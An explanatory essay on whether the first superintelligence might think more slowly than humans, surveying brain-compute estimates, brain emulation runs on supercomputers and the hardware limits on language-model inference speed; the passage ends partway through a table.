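# Whether the first superintelligence would think more slowly than people, and how computing hardware affects when it appears

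## The claim, and what "slower than a human" means

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all intellectual fields. Most writers who discuss one expect it to be fast as well as clever, partly because electronic components switch millions of times faster than nerve cells. A smaller group expects it to think more slowly than a human, at least at first, because the first machine that can match or outdo a human mind may need so much computing power that its builders can run it only at a fraction of human speed. This matters because people would have time to study and react to a mind that takes a month to do one working day's thinking.

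Human-level AI means a system that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Compute means either computing work, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), or computing power, measured in FLOP per second. Developers use compute first for training, when they adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and then for inference, when they run the trained model. How fast a finished system thinks depends on how fast inference runs. Today's leading systems are language models, which read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the world while a system or a person does a task.

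### The 2014 post and its critics

The plainest published statement of the slow view is *The first AI probably won't be very smart* (jpaulson, 2014), a post on the web forum LessWrong. It argues that the first human-level AIs would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. The first argument is about speed. jpaulson wrote that brains have about 86 billion neurons and trillions of connections, so nobody will simulate one efficiently for a long time unless there is some shortcut to intelligence, and noted that a large computer had recently run a brain simulation 2,400 times slower than real time. The post concludes, "The first AIs are not likely to be fast thinkers." Its other arguments concern self-improvement and don't depend on how fast the system thinks. A system that can read its own code may still be unable to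 improve it, and good ideas for improvement may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

One commenter replied that the slowness would not last. The commenter assumed that a "human-level" AI would already run at human speed, and argued that it would probably run twice as fast eighteen months later because of Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in power every couple of years or less. jpaulson answered that he or she expected "human-level thought but 100x as slow as you or I" to come first, and added that Moore's law would probably run out before AI arrived and was already supplying more processor cores rather than faster ones. Other commenters did not see the shift to more cores as an obstacle, because the brain does an enormous number of things at once and a brain-like program could use as many cores as it got.

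The two sides were partly talking about different quantities. Extra cores raise throughput, the total work that all copies of a system complete per second, while faster cores raise serial speed, how fast one copy completes steps that each depend on the one before. Extra cores make a single mind think faster only to the extent that its thinking can run in parallel, and nobody in the thread could know that extent because the program did not exist.

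Another objection, from a commenter, was that thought at a fifth of human speed or slower is not human-level at all, since you could not really have a conversation with such a system. This is partly a dispute about words, but it has some merit. Conversation, driving and emergency medicine all have deadlines, and a mind that misses every deadline cannot do everything a person can. But a proof is no less correct for taking five years when a mathematician would have taken one. It seems clearer to use "human-level" to describe what a system can do given enough time, and to state its speed separately.

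The view was unpopular. A comment under *Community bias in threat evaluation*, another LessWrong post, counted fifteen downvotes against jpaulson and asked the voters to examine their reasons. Downvotes are weak evidence about whether an argument is right, and some of these may have been for jpaulson's treatment of self-improvement. But jpaulson was imprecise, using "smart" in the title and then arguing about speed in the part of the post relevant here.

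### Can a mind be better and slower?

Later in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to fix the vocabulary of the subject, and in it he kept speed and smartness apart. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post of October 2014, summarises the relevant chapter. Bostrom described three forms:

- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
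- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on work that divides into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- A **quality superintelligence** carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the things people can do. Bostrom's analogy was the gap between humans and other animals.

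A slow superintelligence is by definition not a speed superintelligence, so its superiority would have to come from the quality of its thinking or the number of minds it combines. Bostrom also held that each form could eventually produce the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even though they are directly good at different things. If he was right, a slow quality superintelligence could eventually design a fast successor, but it would do so at its own slow pace unless people or other machines did part of the work.

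Adding more minds is a poor substitute for speed on some tasks. One example, from the reading-group post, is finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. Companies, governments and academic fields are the collective intelligences we already have, and they tend to move slowly relative to their members. A chain store reacts to a theft no faster than the one employee present, and the organisation's contribution is the procedures it worked out beforehand, over months or years. A large population of slow minds could likewise be formidable at planning but hopeless at tasks that need a quick response.

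All of this assumes that quality and speed can vary separately. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, had examined that assumption two years earlier in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), which considers an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up equally and there is no outside clock, nothing changes. If only the environment speeds up, the agent is in effect slowed down, but this need not make it less intelligent. It receives more information per action, so it can make better-informed decisions if it has enough compute to process that information. Similarly, if colleagues who take days to answer you replied at once, you would get more done, even though from your own point of view this is the same as being slowed down. Hutter also pointed out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

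In a game with an optimal strategy, such as noughts and crosses, a faster machine cannot play better than a slow one that already follows that strategy. Once two players play optimally, they can differ only in speed and in the information they have.

Hutter did not claim that speed and intelligence are completely separate. He noted that slowing an agent down makes its decisions less intelligent when measured per unit of the environment's time. Many AI programs are also "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run, so a faster machine gives better answers under a deadline. He concluded that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is not trivial. I think the boundary does follow a pattern, though. Quality can be judged separately from speed when the problem stays the same while the agent works on it, as with a theorem or an engine design, but not when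 the situation keeps changing, as in a negotiation or a fight. A slow superintelligence is therefore a coherent idea for problems that stay the same.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) split general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They proposed comparing a system's score on each with the scores of a broad sample of adults. Response speed is not one of the ten. They wrote that it is partly cognitive, because it depends on how well a system chooses its thinking strategy, but that it also depends on hardware and network speed. They still wanted evaluators to measure it on every kind of task, since a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours. In principle, then, a system could outscore nearly all adults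 in all ten faculties and still respond more slowly than any of them.

The term AGI (artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym of human-level AI) first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, which Burnell and colleagues quote. Gubrud required such systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". By that standard, a machine that thinks a hundred times more slowly than a person is not AGI, however capable it is otherwise.

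### At any cost, or at human cost

Speed is tied to price, and the phrase "human-level AI" also has two meanings. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that can do what a human does at any cost and speed from one that can replace a human because it is as cheap and can be used in the same situations. The page gives the example of a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Whether that system counts as human-level depends on the purpose. It counts when the question is how people would respond to human-level AI, or whether such a system might seize resources by illicit means. For questions about wages, economic growth or the ordinary commercial use of AI to build better AI, only a machine as cheap as a human counts.

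The slow view is a claim about the any-cost machine. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought this machine could plausibly come years before the human-cost one, and that people imagine the two arriving together mostly because they lack separate words for them. AI Impacts offered one reason to expect a short gap, which is that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human. But it added that an early system only a few orders of magnitude more expensive than a person might also be much slower, which makes the delay hard to infer from falling hardware prices.

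The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 that AI Impacts describes asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A superintelligence that was slow and far more expensive than human workers could run for years without meeting that definition, so the dates from those surveys don't estimate when a machine will first be able to do the work at any speed or cost.

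A cheap system can still be slow. If a machine thinks at a tenth of human speed but costs a thousandth as much per hour as a human worker, it takes ten hours to do an hour of the worker's thinking, at a hundredth of the price. A price condition therefore excludes slow systems only when whatever makes them slow also makes them expensive.

The term "human-level" can also mislead. Grace pointed out that if a machine's skills develop at different rates, then by the time it has the last human skill it will be far past human level in many others, as computers already are in arithmetic. Its speed may differ between tasks as well. A system might read a thousand pages while a person reads one and still take longer than that person to design an experiment, so any single figure for its speed is an average over some mix of work.

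### A rule for speed, copies and compute

With that caution, one line of arithmetic connects most of the quantities in dispute. Let *s* be the speed multiple: how many seconds of human-equivalent thought one copy of a system completes in one second. Below 1, the copy is slower than a person. Let *c* be the running requirement, the FLOP needed for one second of human-equivalent thought. One copy at speed *s* then uses *s* × *c* FLOP per second, and *N* copies use *N* times as much. If the owner has *C* FLOP per second available and keeps all of it busy,

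*s* × *N* = *C* / *c*

The right-hand side is the number of human-speed minds the hardware can support. The owner can use that capacity to run fewer, faster minds or more, slower ones. Hutter described the same choice for a simulated society, where extra compute can either speed everyone up or add inhabitants without making anyone faster.

As a made-up example, suppose *c* is 10^18 FLOP. The middle column of the table gives the speed of a single copy using all the hardware.

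| Compute available (*C*) | One copy alone | Another way to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP per second | *s* = 0.01; eight hours of thought take 33 days | two copies at *s* = 0.005 |
| 10^18 FLOP per second | *s* = 1 | ten copies at *s* = 0.1 |
| 10^20 FLOP per second | *s* = 100, if serial speed allows | a hundred copies at *s* = 1 |

The top row is jpaulson's prediction. Limited compute alone would make it come true only if all the owner's hardware together could run just one mind, at a hundredth of human speed. That is a demanding condition, and much depends on whether anyone could train such a system with so little hardware.

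Serial speed puts a separate ceiling on *s*. If the steps of a thought must happen one after another and each takes a certain time, adding chips cannot push a single copy past that ceiling. In the bottom row, a ceiling of 0.2 would mean that it takes at least 500 copies to use all the hardware. Together they would do the work of a hundred people, but each would be too slow to keep up a conversation.

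The rule simplifies by assuming that work divides cleanly among chips and that a second of thought needs the same number of operations at any speed. It still shows why price is separate from pace, because the compute for a second of thought costs *c* times the price of one FLOP, whatever the value of *s*.

Over time, more and better chips raise *C*, and better algorithms lower *c*. Researchers often combine the two effects as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The value of *c* also depends on the kind of mind. A brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, may need far more operations than a program that reaches the same answers another way. If someone finds an algorithm with a low *c* when the world already has a lot of hardware, there will be far more chips than the algorithm needs,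 so many copies or very fast ones can run at once. This surplus is called a hardware overhang.

### Where slowness can come from

A system could be slower than a person for at least two separate reasons. It may have too little total compute, which is the case when *C* / *c* is below 1. More chips or a more efficient algorithm would fix this. It may also be limited by serial speed, even if many chips are idle. Fixing that requires faster hardware or a program that needs fewer sequential steps.

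The last cause is the length of the reasoning itself. A model that thinks quickly may still finish late because it needs far more thought than a person to reach the same answer. Developers now often get better answers in this way by using test-time compute, which is extra compute for reasoning, search or repeated attempts while the model answers. Suppose an expert solves a problem in an hour. A model with a speed multiple of 10 that must work through thirty hours' worth of human-equivalent reasoning, most of it dead ends, will need three hours, three times as long as the expert.

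## How much computing a brain-like mind needs

The speed of an artificial mind depends heavily on *c*, the FLOP it needs for one second of human-equivalent thought. Nobody can measure *c* for a machine that doesn't exist yet, so most estimates start from the human brain. Some authors estimate the computing needed to match what the brain achieves. Others estimate the computing needed to copy how the brain works, neuron by neuron or in finer detail, and usually get much larger numbers. The case for a slow first superintelligence depends largely on which approach is right.

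### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with a piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers could already reproduce. The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement in an image. Moravec, a roboticist who wrote vision programs himself, estimated that it makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and that a robot needs about 100 computer instructions for each:

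10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second. Grace (2015), in another post for AI Impacts, converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which is a small difference by the standards of this subject.

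The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is multiplying by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. By his own figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, so scaling by neurons would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10^12 instructions per second. Scaling by volume also assumes that tissue that detects edges does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as tissue that plans or reasons, and it is unclear why it should. As a check, Moravec used Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. That is consistent with his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction.

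Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate a single person when people were plentiful. He therefore based his forecast for human-like machines on when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s. By 2009 he had become more cautious and thought it would take another 20 or 30 years.

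The first date may turn out to be the more accurate one for hardware. At the price Grace found in 2015, about $3 for each billion FLOP per second, hardware matching Moravec's estimate for the brain would have cost $90,000 to buy. Renting it cost about $3 an hour. Grace also estimated that prices were falling tenfold every four years, which would bring the purchase price to $1,000 around 2023. Grace noted that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so either *c* is larger than Moravec thought or the necessary software did not yet exist.

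### Counting synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and worked out an upper one from the brain's parts. Signals pass from one neuron to another across junctions called synapses, so he multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals per second, and the information in each signal:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

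He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, counting one operation for each bit.

Bostrom's firing rate looks much too high. In their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) put typical baseline rates in human recordings at 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, although some cortical neurons may average 10 to 20 or more during a task. With those baseline rates, Bostrom's multiplication gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. He suspected his inputs were too high rather than too low. But counting one operation per bit leaves out whatever a neuron does with signals after they arrive, which could be a lot.

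Bostrom assumed that computing power would double every 12 to 18 months, so the best supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers would get access up to ten years later. These hardware dates have held up well. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 in 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and the American machine El Capitan was above 10^18 by 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 27 machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, ran at 10^17 or more by November 2026.

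Bostrom's software forecast has been less accurate. He made "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for someone to implement them on a powerful enough computer. In 2008 he added that he had only outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, which he thought less than 50% likely.

### A range rather than a single figure

The most careful estimate of this kind is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2020. Carlsmith compared several estimation methods.

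His main method resembles Bostrom's but assumes lower firing rates. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method scales up from artificial systems that perform the same task as some part of the brain, as Moravec did with the retina. A further method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. This limits *c* only if each operation erases at least one bit.

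Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance at its tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The least certain number in the estimate is the FLOP per spike. A value of 100 may be too low if a neuron's branches do elaborate processing of their own, and even 1 may be too high if much of the signalling is redundant. Carlsmith did not use the result to predict when advanced AI would appear, but forecasting models have since used brain estimates like his as inputs.

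Carlsmith's central estimate is small by current standards. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical capacity of xAI's first Colossus cluster, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at over 10^20 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. That is about 10^15 per chip. If Carlsmith's estimate is right and the software existed, one chip could do the arithmetic for one human-speed mind, so a shortage of compute would be a poor reason to expect such a mind to be slow.

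### What it costs to copy a brain

Slow thinking is much more likely with brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only needs to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

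In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power copying a brain might take. The amount depends on how much biological detail the copy has to include. The table gives their estimates, as Grace reported them, for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible, along with the year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power for each.

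| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP per second | Year, on supercomputer price trends | Year, on ordinary computer price trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | when each neuron fires, and which neurons receive the signal | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and electrical currents within each cell | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | the cell's chemistry as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

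The first step down in scale multiplies the requirement by 10,000, and the next multiplies it by another 1,000. Across all the levels Sandberg and Bostrom considered, the requirement ranged from 10^15 to 10^30.

The computing needed to simulate a single neuron shows where this growth comes from. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming signals and fires when it reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues put the computing it needs at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain's 86 billion neurons. A Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, can take over 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^17 per second for the brain. This model still treats each neuron as a single point. Dividing each neuron into a hundred compartments to capture what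 happens along its branches raises the total to about 10^19 FLOP per second. These figures leave out the synapses, which often take more computing than the neurons.

The finest-scale simulations model individual atoms and usually cover billionths of a second or less. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

Nobody knows which level is necessary, so Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain." The Blue Brain project, one attempt to settle the question, set out in 2005 to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons in real time at 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Bostrom wrote that a whole brain at this level would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. His figure implies about ten billion neurons, which is closer to the number in the cerebral cortex alone. With the 10^11 neurons he used elsewhere,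 it would be ten times larger.

The earliest of the roadmap's dates was wrong, because a million dollars did not buy 10^18 FLOP per second in 2019. Machines in that class typically cost about $600 million even in the 2020s, although AI chips working at lower precision are cheaper for the same number of operations. The later date for ordinary computers, 2042, could still prove correct. In Grace's own projection from 2015 prices, emulations would cost the same as a $100-an-hour worker in 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on which of the three levels is necessary.

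### What researchers have actually run

The simulation that did most to shape the slow view ran on Japan's K computer in 2013, using all 82,944 available nodes (separate computers wired together). According to a survey of earlier runs in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the network had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and one second of activity took 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes, to simulate. jpaulson's figure of 2,400 almost certainly came from this run. The network had only about 2% of a human brain's neurons. If the time grew in proportion to the number of synapses, a full brain with 100 trillion of them would have run more than 20,000 times slower than real time, assuming it fit in the machine at all.

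Two later human-scale networks had many more neurons and ran closer to real time. The model in the last row of the table is far smaller and covers part of a monkey's cortex, but it still ran slower than real time.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer run, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes of the K computer | 578 |
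| Whole human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 |

Yamazaki and colleagues built the cerebellum model, which reproduced an eye-movement reflex. Lu and colleagues built the whole-brain model, the Digital Twin Brain, and fitted it to brain scans. They could then predict, moderately well, how people rated the emotional content of images. Zanichelli and colleagues describe both as feasibility studies. Neither network thinks, so these slowdowns measure how fast the simulated neurons run and are only indirect evidence of how fast an emulated person would run.

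In 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, putting detail ahead of size. The simulation had 9 million biologically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on 145,728 nodes. They estimated that the program sustained 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

In the largest run so far, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen that has led the TOP500 since June 2026. The program sustained 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP per second. It used the leaky-container model of the neuron. Biologists don't know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain, so the simulation kept every synapse at a fixed strength and could not learn anything. Feng and colleagues measured how well the program scaled to more nodes but did not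 report its speed relative to real time.

The mouse run did nearly 3,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron each second as the human-scale run. Both figures are per second of machine time, so they don't give *c* directly, but they show how much of a supercomputer's capacity biological detail can use. Fugaku used that capacity to simulate 9 million neurons, about one for every 10,000 in a human brain.

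### Why the arithmetic is often the easy part

The macaque model in the table is small enough that updating its neurons takes less than 2 × 10^11 FLOP per second of brain activity, even at 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond. Its 32 GPUs can do hundreds of trillions of FLOP per second. Signals between neurons add far too little computation to explain why the model still runs fifteen times slower than real time. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), who ran the model, wrote in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons is sending spikes from one node to another.

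When a simulated neuron fires, the program must find the few thousand neurons it connects to and adjust each one slightly. Those neurons are scattered across memory, so the processor spends much more time waiting for data than calculating. Many of them are also on other nodes, so the program must send the spike over the network. In the LineShine run, the average message was 357 bytes long and each process had to reach about 19,000 others. Network links of this kind reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues estimate that messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent one by one.

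They got around part of this by bundling messages and sending spikes early. In real brains, a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, so if a simulated spike isn't due for another 76 steps, which was the average, the program can send it while the processors do something else. The method made the whole program between 59% and 262% faster than standard communication software did. But when Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes gave 93% of the ideal speed-up, and at 18,432 nodes this fell to 71%, because the processors no longer had enough work to fill the time that the messages took.

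Network delay limits how fast an emulation can run. Simulators typically update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so an emulation at human speed has to finish 10,000 rounds of updates each second. At a hundred times human speed, it would have one microsecond for each round. A single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, so a spike due in the next round would arrive late, and adding processors would not fix this. Larger time steps or a different machine would change the limit.

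The computing needed also depends on how often neurons fire. One of IBM's simulations, a cat-scale visual cortex of 1.6 billion neurons, ran about 643 times slower than real time when its neurons averaged one spike per second, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate. An emulation on that machine would have slowed down whenever its neurons became more active.

Hardware trends have made the mismatch worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades or so, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. They also found that the supercomputer El Capitan has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory.

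Memory also limits how slow an emulation can be. Holding the full network on LineShine took at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes) of memory. Running it on four times as many nodes made it a little under four times faster. Someone with less money can choose a smaller machine and accept a slower mind only while the mind still fits in memory. On anything smaller, the program would have to keep moving parts of the mind to and from much slower storage.

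### One emulation on LineShine

LineShine reaches 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP per second on Linpack, the benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking, which keeps processors almost fully occupied. If a human emulation could use the machine equally well, its speed multiple *s* would be that rate divided by *c*.

It probably could not. Feng and colleagues' program sustained about 1% of that rate on roughly four-fifths of the machine. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) gives LineShine's score on HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on moving data, as 2.2 × 10^16, which is also 1% of the Linpack figure. The last column of the table uses the rate Feng and colleagues achieved.

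| Level of detail | *c* | At LineShine's Linpack rate | At the rate of the 2026 brain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | *s* = 2.2; eight hours of thought take under four hours | *s* = 0.024; eight hours take two weeks |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | *s* = 0.00022; eight hours take four years | *s* = 0.0000024; eight hours take about 370 years |

The mouse simulation on Fugaku suggests that the bottom right figure is not too pessimistic, even though detailed neurons need more arithmetic for each piece of data the machine moves. The simulation ran at less than 2% of Fugaku's Linpack score, which is 4.42 × 10^17 according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

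The most powerful machine on the TOP500 might run a spiking emulation of one person about 40 times slower than real time, a slowdown of the same order of magnitude as the one Lu and colleagues measured on their GPUs. Better software could remove much of that slowdown. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a spike arrives, rather than at every step, could cut the computing needed by a factor of roughly 100, though the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once. They think real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible "in the not-too-distant future" on a large cluster. AI clusters also have more raw capacity than the machines on the TOP500. With a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second, the first Colossus could in theory run a spiking emulation at 100 times human speed, or at about human speed if it ran at only 1% of that peak.

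None of this is enough to emulate a brain in real time at the electrophysiology level. Even at its full theoretical rate, Colossus would run one person a hundred times slower than real time, and at 1% of that rate, ten thousand times slower. An emulation that needed this much detail would fit jpaulson's prediction well if someone built it with today's hardware.

### Whether an AI has to copy the brain

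A machine could be intelligent without a brain's wiring, and today's leading AI systems don't copy it. A simulation of neurons reproduces everything they do, including whatever contributes nothing to thought. Moravec pointed out that his figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time. Such programs could need far less computing than a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain neuron by neuron takes about 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly what Moravec thought sufficient for a human.

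Bostrom accepted that such shortcuts probably exist, but pointed out that they might not be available for the first human-level machine. To replace a thousand neurons with code that needs less computing, researchers have to know what those neurons do together. If they can learn this only by first building a working copy of the whole brain, the first human-level machine has to run without the shortcuts. In that case, the first emulation could be very slow, and it would speed up as researchers used it to learn which details they could drop.

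A designer who ignores the brain avoids its waste but also loses its algorithms. Grace described an extreme possibility in which the brain relies on undiscovered algorithms, and only enormous amounts of hardware could make up for not knowing them. A brain-based estimate is therefore a ceiling on *c* only for someone who knows how to build the equivalent of a brain. Other designs could need far less computing or far more.

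Bostrom's timing problem matters only if emulation comes first, and the state of neuroscience makes that unlikely. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The original release included only 104 fully checked cells out of some 16,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no one will ever be able to record every neuron in a living human brain, so researchers would have to infer how the cells behave from their structure, which they can't yet do reliably even in small animals. By the time they can, computers will probably be much faster.

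## What limits the speed of a single AI system

A common argument that AI will think quickly compares neurons with computer chips. A neuron typically fires between one and a hundred times a second, while a modern chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. If the speed of thought were proportional to the speed of these parts, an AI would think at least ten million times faster than a person.

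Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, replied to this argument in January 2024 in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He pointed out that a chip achieves almost nothing in a single tick. On Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip of the time, reaching the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Language models spend most of their effort on matrix multiplication, which combines a list of numbers with a large grid of stored ones. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks, and one big enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model had about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen one after the other:

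100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

At that rate a model writes 50 tokens a second, and the clock ticks about 28 million times for each one.

Erdil's figure was for the hardware of its day, used efficiently. In *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), he reported that one company had served Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, at about 150 tokens a second in 2024. Splitting each multiplication among several chips shortens it. If each of the 200 multiplications took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second, although the chips would do very little arithmetic in that time.

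### How a language model produces a token

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that its developers adjusted in training. To produce a token, the chip fetches the first layer's weights from memory, multiplies them by numbers that represent the text so far, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer, so it cannot start on a token until it has the previous one.

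Reading differs from writing because all the tokens of a question exist before the model starts, so the chips can process them together. The wait still grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that each extra block of text adds more delay than the last in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, while in two of Anthropic's Claude models each block adds nearly the same delay.

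When a model runs on one chip and the text is short, Erdil takes the time per token to be the larger of two quantities:

- memory time = size of the weights ÷ speed of reading memory
- arithmetic time = 2 FLOP × number of weights × number of users ÷ FLOP per second

Llama 3 8B, a small model, has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. An H100 GPU reads 3,300 gigabytes a second from memory, so fetching the weights for each token takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A single user would therefore get about 200 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

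This is why providers serve many people at once, which is called batching. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can apply it to every user's text. In this example, it could serve about 300 users before the arithmetic took as long as the fetching. Each user would still get 200 tokens a second, at about a three-hundredth of the price.

In practice, batching slows each user down. The model stores notes on every token so far and rereads them for each new token. Unlike the weights, these notes are different for every user. Erdil calculated that Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, must read 36 gigabytes of notes per user for each new token once the text reaches 100,000 tokens. With more than seven users, the notes take longer to read than the weights. A system would slow down for the same reason during a long train of thought, unless its designers compressed the notes. DeepSeek-V3's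 notes take up about a sixth as much memory per token as Mistral Large 2's.

### Why more chips stop helping

Memory speed is the main limit in many ordinary set-ups. For example, it was the main bottleneck in *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that reason before translating a text. Dividing a model's weights among several chips can increase its speed, because each chip has less to read from memory.

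But each chip then has only part of every result, and the chips must combine their parts before the next multiplication can start. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer in a standard design. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges for every token. With *n* chips, and about a microsecond for a message to pass from one chip to the next, his simplified formula is:

time per token = 320 × 2 microseconds × (√*n* − 1) + (time for one chip to read all the weights) ÷ *n*

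The table applies this to Llama 3 70B on H100s. The first row is hypothetical, because the model does not fit on one chip at two bytes per weight.

| Chips per copy | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 | 24 |
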